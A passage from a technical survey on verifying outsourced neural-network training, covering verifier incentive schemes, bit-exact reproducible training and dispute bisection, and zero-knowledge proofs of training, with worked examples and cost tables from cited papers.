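Rewarding verifiers for catching cheats does not solve this problem. In the $100,000 job, replaying 44 of 1,000 intervals costs the verifier $4,400. If one job in 1,000 is fraudulent, the reward for catching it must exceed $4.4 million to make checking worthwhile, and it must grow as deterrence makes fraud rarer. Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers can report only "success" or "fail" and checking costs anything, no system of payments can make constant honesty the best choice for both sides.

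Their solution gives verifiers something to find in honest proofs. The prover secretly trains some stages (20% in the experiments) with one of two alternative seeds. These flagged stages are still genuine training, so they don't harm the model. The verifier has to report whether each stage it checks is normal, flag 1 or flag 2, and earns a reward for each flag it identifies correctly. With only one kind of flag, the verifier could report a flag whenever the normal seed failed to reproduce a stage, without checking further.

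Five verifiers check the same stages, and the prover reveals its flags only after they have committed to their reports. A verifier who disagrees with the majority loses twice the reward for a flag. If 20% of the stages are flagged, a verifier who reports every stage as normal loses an average of 0.4 times that reward per stage. An honest verifier profits if the reward is more than 5.5 times the cost of repeating a stage.

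The flags make cheating harder to detect, because a prover can present a false stage as flag 1 or flag 2. When the normal seed fails, the verifier tries one of the alternatives, and if that fails too, it assumes the other is correct. It therefore contradicts the prover only half the time. With five honest verifiers, the majority rejects a false stage with probability 1/2. If two of the five collude with the prover, this falls to 1/8, so the verifiers must check four times as many stages.

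Checking 50 of the 1,000 stages took each verifier 6.1% of the training time, so five verifiers together used about 30%. That is a lot of computation for a scheme meant to avoid repeating the work, although checking ten stages would take much less.

Other systems fund some of the checking regardless of how much fraud it finds. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for verifying neural-network computations, combines volunteers with random audits. A volunteer who challenges a result must put down a deposit, and whichever side loses the dispute forfeits its deposit. Users pay for the random audits through service fees, so some checking continues even when volunteers have no reason to take part. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) assumes that a separate mechanism makes auditors report truthfully, so its analysis applies only where the verifier's dilemma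 has already been solved.

*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) describes a blockchain with flags and deposits that is secured by model training instead of the otherwise useless calculations that secure Bitcoin. Participants can't choose their roles, and the system randomly divides them into groups with, for example, five verifiers checking 20 provers. Each completed training stage gives a prover a small chance of adding the next block and earning a reward. The seed for each stage depends on the latest block, the prover's deposit and the previous checkpoint, so a prover can't work out the whole batch order in advance.

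Because verifiers check every job, the penalties can be small. If replay exposes a false stage half the time, Cao and colleagues show that a penalty of

1 / (2^q − 1)

times the payment for the job is enough, where q is the number of stages checked. For five checks, that is about 3% of the payment. In a simulation with 1,000 participants, up to 86.8% of the computing went into new training, and the rest went into checking and repeated training. The simulation did not train any models, however, so it could not show whether honest replays would match.

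Cao and colleagues assume that participants can remove rounding differences by using the same software or by comparing only the leading digits of each result. Using the same software may not be enough, because Suliman and colleagues found small differences between GPU models even with deterministic operations. Comparing only the leading digits would help in most cases, but two nearly equal numbers can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and this could happen to any of a model's millions of weights.

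## How can replay be made exact and a dispute narrowed to one operation?

Zhao and colleagues' verifiers reject a training stage if the replayed weights differ at all from the logged ones. This is fair to honest trainers only if repeating the same training always produces identical weights, which ordinary training software does not ensure even on a single GPU. Since 2024, several groups have made training exactly repeatable. When two parties disagree about such a run, they can trace the disagreement to one operation, and a third party can settle it by recomputing only that operation.

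### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The 32-bit version, FP32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example with the numbers 10⁸, 10⁻⁶ and −10⁸:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

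Floating-point addition is not associative, so the way terms are grouped can change the result. In FP32, (10⁻⁶ + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, because neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart and adding a millionth changes nothing. Computing 10⁻⁶ + (10⁸ − 10⁸) instead gives 10⁻⁶, because the large numbers cancel first.

A neural network's matrix multiplications consist of sums like these, often with thousands of terms. A GPU splits each sum among many threads and then combines their partial results. A GPU with a different number of cores may split the sum at different points and so round differently. The software also chooses among several kernels, the programs that carry out one operation on the GPU, and each may add the terms in a different order.

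Two runs on the same GPU can differ because of atomic additions. When the GPU computes gradients, groups of threads work on parts of the same total, and each group adds its part as soon as it finishes. Small variations in timing change the order of the additions.

Even with a fixed order of addition, different chips can produce different results. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that some chips round once when they compute a × b + c and others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a difference in the last digit carries over and can grow.

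### What exact agreement changes

If honest runs always match exactly, the verifier can compare hashes instead of weights. For the ResNet-20 run of 78,000 steps, hashes of all the checkpoints take about 2.5 MB, while the full checkpoints take 84 GB. The prover still has to save some full checkpoints, but it can recompute the others from them.

Comparing hashes also removes the tolerance δ. An interpolated checkpoint, a gradient from half a batch and a small change to a few weights all produce the wrong hash, however small the error. A developer who wants to misreport its data needs a false batch that produces bit-for-bit identical weights. Exact replay still does not stop a thief who hides code in the training program that pulls the weights towards the stolen ones, and it does not expose a false interval that nobody replays.

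Honest provers also lose their margin for error. If a faulty memory chip flips one bit, every later hash will probably be wrong, and a verifier can't tell from the hashes alone whether the cause was an accident or fraud.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) describe a method that gives a trainer and an auditor identical results on different GPUs. Both compute each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and round its output to 32 bits. The 64-bit results usually differ only in the last few digits, so rounding removes most of the differences.

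Rounding fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers. The trainer gets 2.4999 and rounds to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs its rounding decisions. The auditor sees in the log that the trainer rounded down, and uses 2 as well.

The auditor must not copy every rounding decision the trainer makes. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up, so both get 3. If the auditor copied "down", it would get 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its value is far enough from the rounded result, and otherwise records "ignore".

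Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. They used three NVIDIA GPU models (A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti), and the auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly for every pair of GPU models. The table lists the resources needed for one training step.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 23 million | 117 million |
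| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed rounding log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections the auditor needed | about 25 | about 21 |

The extra time is modest, but the slowdown compared with ordinary training would be larger if the baseline also used 64-bit arithmetic. Storage is the main drawback. For ResNet-50, the log for one step is about as large as a checkpoint of the weights, and the full run of 100 epochs would need about 7.5 TB. The method does better on GPT-2, which has many weights but produces fewer intermediate values. The paper reports that it uses over 140 times less storage than proof-of-learning on GPT-2, assuming 2.78 GB per checkpoint. If each checkpoint held only the weights, at four bytes each, it would take about 0.47 GB, and the saving would fall to about 25 times.

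The auditor used fewer than one in ten million of the log's entries, so almost all of the log is unnecessary. When the researchers dropped the last five bits of each 32-bit number, the auditor needed no corrections. They tested only three GPU models, so this may not hold for others.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the auditor. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU can find values that their two GPUs will round differently and choose whichever direction they prefer. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little control to plant a chosen backdoor. In their tests, changing the GPU moved the final weights by about 1.1, compared with 133 for changing the order of the data.

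A trainer could change the replay more by recording false rounding directions for values far from a rounding boundary. The published correction rule uses only the direction of rounding, so an auditor who followed it literally would apply these false directions too. The auditor can prevent this by correcting only values close to a boundary.

### Finding the disputed step

Suppose two workers start with the same weights and train for a million steps, but their final hashes differ. A referee can find a step that one of them got wrong without doing any training. It asks both for the hash of their weights halfway through. If the hashes match, the dispute lies in the second half, and if they differ, it lies in the first. The referee then halves the remaining range in the same way. If the runs separate at step 700,000, the search begins like this:

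| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | same | 500,000–1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | different | 500,000–750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | same | 625,000–750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | same | 687,500–750,000 |

Twenty rounds of halving narrow a million steps to one, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The workers agree on the weights before that step and disagree on the weights after it, so at least one of them computed the step incorrectly. Each worker has sent only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A worker can't hide cheating by returning to the honest weights for part of the run, because the search only has to find one step that starts from agreed weights and ends with disputed ones.

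Srivastava and colleagues use this search to let a judge check an auditor's claim that the trainer cheated. The auditor retrains the model and compares the root of its Merkle tree with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the two follow the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. The judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

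*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system designed at Gensyn, a company that builds networks for outsourced machine learning. The system adapts refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary computer programs. A client gives the same job to two or more workers, and a referee with little computing power resolves any disagreement. The client can act as the referee.

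Halving the range is not the fastest method in practice, because the workers need a hash for whichever step the referee asks about. Hashing the weights and optimizer state takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights, which is too slow to do at every step. Verde's workers instead save a limited number of checkpoints and send all their hashes together. With 100 checkpoints, the million-step dispute goes as follows:

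1. The workers compare hashes from every 10,000th step and find the first interval on which they disagree.
2. They retrain that interval, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and compare again.
3. They retrain the disputed 100 steps and compare every step.

This takes three exchanges instead of 20, and each worker repeats 10,100 steps, or about 1% of the run. The checkpoints of an 8-billion-weight model take about 3.2 TB for the weights alone, or roughly three times that with Adam's optimizer state.

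### Finding the disputed operation

For a large model, repeating the disputed step may take more memory than the referee has. Verde therefore divides the step into operations, such as one matrix multiplication or one update to the optimizer state. Both workers list the operations in the same order and record what each one does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs.

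The hash of each checkpoint is the root of a Merkle tree built from this list, so a worker can't change its account of the step after the search has found it. The referee looks for the first entry that differs and decides between the workers according to what differs:

- If they describe different operations or connections, the referee checks the client's model.
- If they give different inputs, the referee traces the input back to the agreed checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which they agreed. Only the worker with the correct input can provide a valid Merkle path or a matching earlier output.
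- If they agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes that operation.

Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can divide even the largest matrix multiplications into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

If at least one worker is honest, the referee accepts the correct result, however many others cheat. This guarantee depends on both the search and honest workers getting exactly the same results. Otherwise, the referee would find a harmless rounding difference and penalize an honest worker.

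### Making every chip add in the same order

Gensyn's library RepOps (Reproducible Operators) makes the workers' results match by fixing the order of operations. In a matrix multiplication, each entry in the result is a sum, and RepOps adds its terms one after another in a fixed order. The sums are separate, so a GPU can still compute many entries at once without affecting any of them. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials, which chip makers may implement differently.

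Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, the standard training software, using FP32 on single GPUs.

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT | A100 | 312% |
| Training a Llama model (1 billion) | T4 | 374% |
| Training a Llama model (1 billion) | A100 | 67% |
| Fine-tuning a Llama model (8 billion) | A100 | 126% |

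Larger matrices slow down less because they have more entries to compute in parallel. But even in the best case, each worker takes 67% longer, so two workers use 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. The comparison also favours RepOps, because developers usually train large models in 16-bit or smaller formats, for which GPUs have much faster circuits.

Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, have since measured the overhead in a full training run. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) using 48 H100 GPUs. The run took 80,957 steps and about 28 days. Anyone can replay any step on one device, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and compare the result with the published hash.

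The replay has to reproduce the work of 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues defined the training data as a single sequence that does not depend on the number of GPUs, and generated each random number from the seed and its position. They also fixed the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients, so a single device can add them in the same order.

Open-1B trained 5.2 times more slowly than the same design would have in ordinary 16-bit PyTorch on the same 48 GPUs. The gap was larger on eight GPUs, at 6.8 times, mainly because a slow network delayed PyTorch more on the larger cluster. The researchers used 8-bit arithmetic for most matrix multiplications because reproducible 16-bit training was slower still, taking 12 times as long as PyTorch on eight GPUs. The 8-bit arithmetic seems to have affected the model, since its final loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version trained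 on the same data. Hashing the model added about six seconds to a typical step of 28 seconds, though moving the hashing to the GPUs could remove most of the delay.

At this system's speed on one H100, replaying a typical step takes about 15 minutes and replaying the whole run takes about 2.4 years. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so volunteers could divide the audit into about 810 pieces, most of which would take one GPU about a day. But auditors depend on Gensyn's software because RepOps is proprietary. The company's public toolchain, the *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, supports running finished models but not training them.

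### Deterministic kernels

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) saw no effective way to prove the computations in frontier training, partly because rounding and the order of addition made results inconsistent. Developers have since adopted deterministic kernels, not for proof but so that they can repeat a run exactly and find out why it went wrong. In reinforcement learning, the kernels also help avoid rounding differences between the program that generates text and the one that trains the model on it, which can distort the training.

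*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a leading Chinese language model, describes deterministic kernels for the whole training process. In the attention layers, which relate the parts of a text to each other, each GPU core sums its gradients in its own area of memory. The GPU then combines these totals in a fixed order instead of using atomic additions. According to the report, the effect on speed is minimal.

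Other measurements vary widely. Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a popular attention program, reduced the speed of the gradient computation by up to 37.9%. They made that computation up to 1.28 times faster by rearranging the work so that fewer cores had to wait. For training as a whole, *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported slowdown of only 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models.

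These low figures are for repeating a run on the same kind of hardware with the same setup. Using a different number of GPUs can change the results by changing where they split a sum. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this for matrices shared among GPUs by fixing the order of addition within and between GPUs. Software updates can also change results. PyTorch guarantees deterministic results only within one release on one platform, and Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that even a new GPU driver can alter the last bits.

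Adding numbers in a fixed order doesn't have to be slow. A GPU that adds 1,024 numbers one after another needs 1,023 steps. If it adds them in pairs, then keeps adding the results in pairs, it needs only ten rounds of parallel additions. Yang and colleagues built this paired order into Triton, a widely used compiler for GPU programs. Of the 27 kernels they tested, 19 ran within 10% of their speed when the order wasn't fixed.

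### Getting different chips to agree

A verifier with different chips can also imitate the trainer's arithmetic. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used tests to work out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add when they multiply matrices, then reproduced the results exactly on a CPU. The trainer doesn't have to slow down, but the verifier has to do GPU work on a much slower chip and must know which kernels the trainer used. Yang and colleagues provide part of that information. They reproduced the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA's closed library cuBLAS bit for bit on three recent GPU models, except where a bug they found in the library affected the results.

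Rhyner and colleagues avoid the problem by making the sums exact, so their order doesn't matter. They use MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scale. Before scaling, every value is a multiple of 0.5 and the largest is 6. Every product is therefore a multiple of 0.25, and the largest is 36, or 144 units of 0.25. FP32 can represent every whole number of these units up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If all the blocks have the same scale, a GPU can therefore add more than 116,000 products in any order without rounding.

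Scales differ in practice, so the software checks whether each sum is certain to fit. In a test on web text, 99.2% of the matrix results needed no more than 24 bits. When a result fails the check, the software recomputes it with a slower exact method. It uses the same method directly for attention and most of the weight gradients.

Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got identical weights and optimizer states on both. On AMD GPUs, their method slowed training steps by 12% to 61% for larger inputs and by up to 77% for smaller ones, compared with ordinary MXFP4. These slowdowns are far smaller than Open-1B's. However, 200 steps is a short test, and the method works only for MXFP4.

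### Is exact agreement necessary?

*TAO* searches for the disputed operation but tolerates small rounding differences. It argues against deterministic replay because that gives up the chip makers' fastest software and restricts which hardware people can use. *TAO* instead measures normal rounding differences for each operation on four GPU models and sets a separate limit for each operation. A challenger follows the operations until the difference at one exceeds its limit. The referee then applies a mathematical bound on rounding error or asks a small committee to vote.

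This slowed an 8-billion-weight language model by only 0.3%, and no attack succeeded against the measured limits. With the looser mathematical bound, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded. But these tests covered running finished models, where errors can build up over only one pass through the network. In training, a worker could make a small permitted change at every step for a million steps, and the tests did not measure how much these changes could alter the model.

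### What if the workers collude?

Refereed delegation fails if every worker cheats. If the workers submit different false results, the referee exposes all but one as false and accepts the remaining one. If they all submit the same false result, the referee checks nothing because there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues warn that workers may also share a fault unintentionally, for example because they rent machines in the same data centre.

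A lazy worker can also match another worker's hashes by copying them. Zhao and colleagues prevented copying by giving each prover a different batch order, but workers in a refereed system must all use the same order. Workers could instead commit to their results and reveal them only after everyone has committed. This stops them from copying published results, but not from colluding privately. Stakes and penalties can make collusion less attractive.

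All the workers also need the training data and the starting weights, so a company that fine-tunes a secret model can accept only auditors it trusts with those weights. The referee needs much less, but if it must recompute an operation to settle the dispute, a worker has to give it the inputs to that operation. A worker could stall at this point, so the rules have to treat a missed deadline as a loss.

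The second training run takes the most computation. Finding the disputed operation takes little, but the search can't begin until someone else has also trained the model. A client can pay for two small fine-tuning jobs more easily than a regulator can repeat a developer's largest run. Without a full second run, the regulator can still spot-check individual steps by replaying them exactly, though this would miss most lies that affect only a few steps.

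## How can a short cryptographic proof replace rerunning a training step?

To settle a dispute by exact replay, a second party must repeat the training with access to the data and the weights. With a succinct proof, only the prover needs that access. The prover trains the model, does a great deal of extra computing to turn its record of the run into a short proof, and sends only the proof. The verifier checks it without rerunning any training steps.

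*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT). The prover first commits to its data and to the randomness used in training, such as the order of the batches. After training, it commits to the model and proves that running the public training algorithm on the committed data and randomness produces the committed model. This definition is stricter than that of proof-of-learning because it requires that no prover with a feasible amount of computation, even one that uses far more than training requires, can get a different model accepted, except with negligible probability.

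A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true, and succinct if it is much shorter than the computation it covers. A proof can have either property without the other. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that the cryptocurrency industry often uses "ZK" for proofs that are merely succinct. A succinct proof is enough if the inspector may see the training data, but it must also be zero-knowledge if the company keeps that data from the inspector.

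### Writing a training step as equations

Most proof systems work with additions and multiplications in a finite field. For a prime number p, the field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and results wrap around at p. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9, and 98 represents −3. Arithmetic in a field is exact, so two computers always get the same answer. Garg and colleagues use a prime with 128 binary digits.

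Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a training step, consists entirely of additions and multiplications. For one layer of a fully connected network, the equations given by Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, amount to the following, with plain gradient descent as the optimizer:

Z = A W (forward pass)

G_A = G_Z Wᵀ (gradient passed back to the previous layer)

G_W = Aᵀ G_Z (gradient for the weights)

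W′ = W − η G_W (update)

A holds the layer's inputs for the whole batch, W its weights and Z its outputs. Each G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the quantity in its subscript, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. If these equations hold in every layer and the prover has handled the functions between the layers correctly, the step is correct.

### Checking a matrix product at a random point

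The sum-check protocol lets the verifier check the product Z = A W at one random point instead of multiplying the matrices itself, which would mean repeating the training. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The protocol turns each matrix into a polynomial. If the rows and columns are numbered 0 and 1, the polynomial for C is

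C̃(x, y) = 19(1 − x)(1 − y) + 22(1 − x)y + 43x(1 − y) + 50xy.

At x = 0 and y = 1, every term except the second is zero, so the result is 22, the entry in row 0 and column 1. The polynomial also has values at points that don't correspond to any entry. Suppose the verifier picks x = 3 and y = 5 at random. Then C̃(3, 5) = 166, which is 65 in the field with p = 101.

The polynomials for A and B follow the usual rule for multiplying a row by a column:

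C̃(3, 5) = Ã(3, 0) B̃(0, 5) + Ã(3, 1) B̃(1, 5) = 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 = 166.

For large matrices this sum has thousands of terms, so the verifier makes the prover reduce it to a single product:

1. The prover sends the polynomial g(t) = Ã(3, t) B̃(t, 5), which is (7 + t)(10 + 2t) = 70 + 24t + 2t².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) matches the claimed value. The sum is 70 + 96 = 166, or 65 in the field, so it does.
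3. The verifier picks a random value for t, say 9, and computes g(9) = 448, or 44 in the field.
4. The prover reveals Ã(3, 9) = 16 and B̃(9, 5) = 28, and proves that both agree with its commitments to A and B. Their product is 448, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the top-left entry of C is 20 instead of 19. At the point (3, 5), that entry is multiplied by (1 − 3)(1 − 5) = 8, so the claimed value rises from 166 to 174, or 73 in the field. The true polynomial g no longer passes step 2, because its two values add up to 65. The prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 70 + 32t + 2t², whose values add up to 73. At t = 9 this gives 520, or 15 in the field. The committed matrices still give 44, so the verifier rejects the claim.

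The prover can't adapt its polynomial to t = 9 because it must send the polynomial before the verifier picks t. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the false one passes the check with probability at most 2/101. The verifier could also have missed the false matrix earlier by picking x = 1 or y = 1, which adds about another 2%. In a field with about 2¹²⁸ numbers, the combined chance of missing the error falls to about 10⁻³⁸.

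A spot check of a training log finds a false step only if it checks that step. A sum-check works on a polynomial that encodes the matrix, and a single false entry changes that polynomial at almost every point. Checking one random point is therefore almost certain to expose the false entry, however large the matrix is.

For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the sum has 1,024 terms. Each round of the protocol halves the number of terms, so there are ten rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. Multiplying the matrices takes about a billion multiplications, and the sum-check adds only a few million to the prover's work. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that many systems for neural networks build on this protocol because it suits computations arranged in layers.

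The commitments take the prover more computation. A Merkle tree over the entries of A would let the prover open any one of them, but Ã(3, 9) combines all four. The prover therefore needs a polynomial commitment, which fixes the whole polynomial and lets the prover open it at any point. Sun and colleagues build theirs on elliptic curves, where each operation takes far longer than an ordinary multiplication. Garg and colleagues use hashes, which are faster to compute but make the proofs larger.

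The sum-check does not hide the data by itself. In the example, the verifier learns something about A and B from g, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) warns designers to prevent such leaks. In the version used by Garg and colleagues, the prover first commits to a random polynomial q. The verifier then picks a random number c, and the prover runs the check on c × g + q instead of g, so that q masks g.

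The prover can compute each "random" choice by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the two parties don't have to exchange messages in every round and anyone can check the proof later. A cheating prover could then try different false polynomials in private until the hash gave a value that let one pass, so the chance of success per attempt has to be extremely small.

### Rounding

The weights and data of a neural network are fractions, but a finite field contains only whole numbers. Designers therefore store each number as a whole multiple of a small unit, a format called fixed point. If the unit is 0.01, the prover stores 1.11 as 111 and 2.22 as 222. Their product is 24,642, which stands for 2.4642 in units of 0.0001. Each multiplication adds digits after the point. If each number has 16 binary digits after the point, a product of eight such numbers has 128.

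The prover has to round, but rounding is neither an addition nor a multiplication. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* uses the same two numbers to explain that earlier proof systems could establish that 1.11 × 2.22 is 2.4642 but not that it is roughly 2.46. The usual solution is for the prover to supply the rounded result and the remainder:

24,642 = 100 × 246 + 42.

The verifier checks this equation and a proof that the remainder lies between −50 and 49. Without that proof, the prover could claim a rounded result of 100 and a remainder of 14,642.

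Sun and colleagues stored each number in 32 bits, with 16 of them after the binary point. No number grew too large for this format in their experiments, but if one had, an honest prover could not have completed the proof. Because fixed-point arithmetic is exact, the verifier doesn't need to allow for hardware differences, so there is no tolerance δ for a forger to exploit. But the proof covers only runs that used fixed-point arithmetic, so a developer who trained in floating point would have to retrain in fixed point or use one of the newer systems that can prove floating-point steps.

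### Functions between the layers

ReLU, the most common function between layers in image classifiers, replaces negative numbers with zero. But a field doesn't distinguish negative numbers from positive ones. In a field of 101 elements, for example, 98 and −3 are the same element. Early systems avoided this problem by replacing ReLU with squaring, which changes the network. Garg and colleagues similarly replaced the smooth curve of logistic regression with three straight lines.

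Sun and colleagues prove ReLU exactly by having the prover write each number in binary. With four digits, the first of which counts as −8, the number −3 is 1101, because −8 + 4 + 1 = −3, and 5 is 0101. Let b₃ be the first digit and b₀ the last. The prover then has to satisfy three kinds of equation:

- b(b − 1) = 0 for each digit b, which forces it to be 0 or 1
- z = −8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀, so the digits really represent z
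- a = (1 − b₃)z, so the output a is 0 when z is negative and z otherwise.

The backward pass uses the same first digit to decide whether the gradient passes through. Splitting numbers into binary digits turns one comparison into many equations, and the prover has to commit to dozens of these digits for every ReLU and its gradient.

Binary digits help less with functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. For these functions, designers use lookup arguments. Both parties start with a table of inputs and correct outputs, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

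Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, use a lookup method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 2, 3 and 5, where each number stands for one input and its output, and the prover used 2, 5 and 2. The prover counts how often it used each table entry, and the verifier checks the following equation at a random α:

1/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 5) + 1/(α − 2) = 2/(α − 2) + 0/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 5).

If the prover had used 4, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(α − 4). No term on the right could match it, so the two sides would differ at almost every α.

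The size of the table limits the precision. A table covering every 16-bit input has 65,536 rows, but one covering every 32-bit input would have more than four billion, so designers have to use fewer digits or split each number into parts and look up each part separately.

### Proving the order of the batches

The proof also has to show that each step used the right examples. Otherwise, a prover who has committed to a dataset could train repeatedly on one convenient batch, or on data from outside the dataset. Garg and colleagues have the prover commit to the shuffled order and prove that the training used the committed examples in that order.

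To check that the list (9, 3, 7) is a rearrangement of (3, 7, 9), the verifier can compare two products at a random γ:

(γ + 9)(γ + 3)(γ + 7) = (γ + 3)(γ + 7)(γ + 9).

If the lists contained different numbers, the products would be different polynomials and would almost certainly differ at γ. This check accepts any rearrangement of the same numbers. To enforce the declared order, the protocol adds to each number a random multiple of its position in that order before comparing the products.

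### From one step to a whole run

If every step had its own proof, the total proof size would grow with the number of steps. Most succinct proof systems also need the full record of the computation in memory at once. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to prove linear regression, one of the simplest forms of machine learning, which ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine after 2,000 data points.

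Sun and colleagues reduce the growth by proving many layers and steps together. A sum-check proof for a network normally starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, because checking a layer's output leaves the verifier with a claim about its input. ReLU interrupts this sequence because the prover must commit to the binary digits of the values that pass through it. But once commitments fix the values on both sides of a layer, the verifier no longer has to check the layers in order.

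The prover can therefore stack similar operations from different layers and steps. For N matrix products Zₙ = AₙWₙ, the verifier picks random weights rₙ and checks that

Σ rₙ (Zₙ − AₙWₙ) = 0.

If any product is wrong, the sum is almost certainly nonzero. A single sum-check covers all N products and is only slightly longer than a sum-check for one product.

Sun and colleagues tested this on a network with eight hidden layers and about 10 million weights, using batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images on an A100 GPU. The table gives the average resource use per training step.

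| | Proving time | Commitments and proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 49 s | 835 kB | 46 s |
| All layers of one step together | 6.2 s | 282 kB | 6.3 s |
| 16 steps together | 0.84 s | 62 kB | 0.84 s |
| 1,024 steps together | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.19 s |

Proving more than 16 steps together brought no further speedup because the GPU ran out of memory, although the proofs continued to shrink. The prover also has to keep the checkpoints for all the steps it proves together. At the rate in the last row, a run of 78,000 steps would still need about 680 MB of commitments and proofs, and the verifier would take about four hours to check them.

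Recursive composition removes this growth. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a system called Kaizen that uses it. After each step t, the prover makes a proof πₜ of two facts:

- One training step leads from the committed weights Wₜ₋₁ to the committed weights Wₜ.
- The verifier's checks would accept the previous proof, πₜ₋₁.

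The prover can prove that the previous proof is valid because checking a proof is itself a computation, which can be written as equations. The proof π₃ therefore covers step 3 and the validity of π₂, which covers step 2 and the validity of π₁. The verifier checks only the last proof, whose length doesn't grow with the number of steps. The prover doesn't have to fix that number in advance.

This adds work for the prover at every step, because it must also prove that it checked the previous proof. Kaizen reduces the amount to check by using commitments that the prover can combine. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen was 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs and used less than 1/200 of the memory.

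A chain of proofs also has to be built in order, but a prover that can merge any two proofs can merge many pairs at once. *ZKTorch* (2025), a system for proving the outputs of trained models, merges proofs in parallel and reduced proving time by up to a factor of six.

### What the first systems cost

General-purpose proof systems were too slow to be practical for neural networks. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* puts the time to prove a single use of the image classifier VGG16 with a standard system at more than ten years. A system designed for such classifiers was 18,000 times more efficient, which would cut the proving time to several hours. Training takes far more computation than a single use, so the first proofs of training covered small models.

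| | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, one pass through 262,144 records | 70 min | under 350 MB | 27 s |
| zkDL | Fully connected network, 10 million weights | 0.86 s per step | 8.7 kB per step | 0.19 s per step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 22 min per step | 1.36 MB for any run | 0.10 s for any run |
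| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 s per step | 165 kB for any run | 0.02 s for any run |

The proving times are not directly comparable because the systems proved different models. The Kaizen figure comes from the February 2024 version of the paper. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes Kaizen's network as a simplified VGG-11. The batches contained only 16 images.

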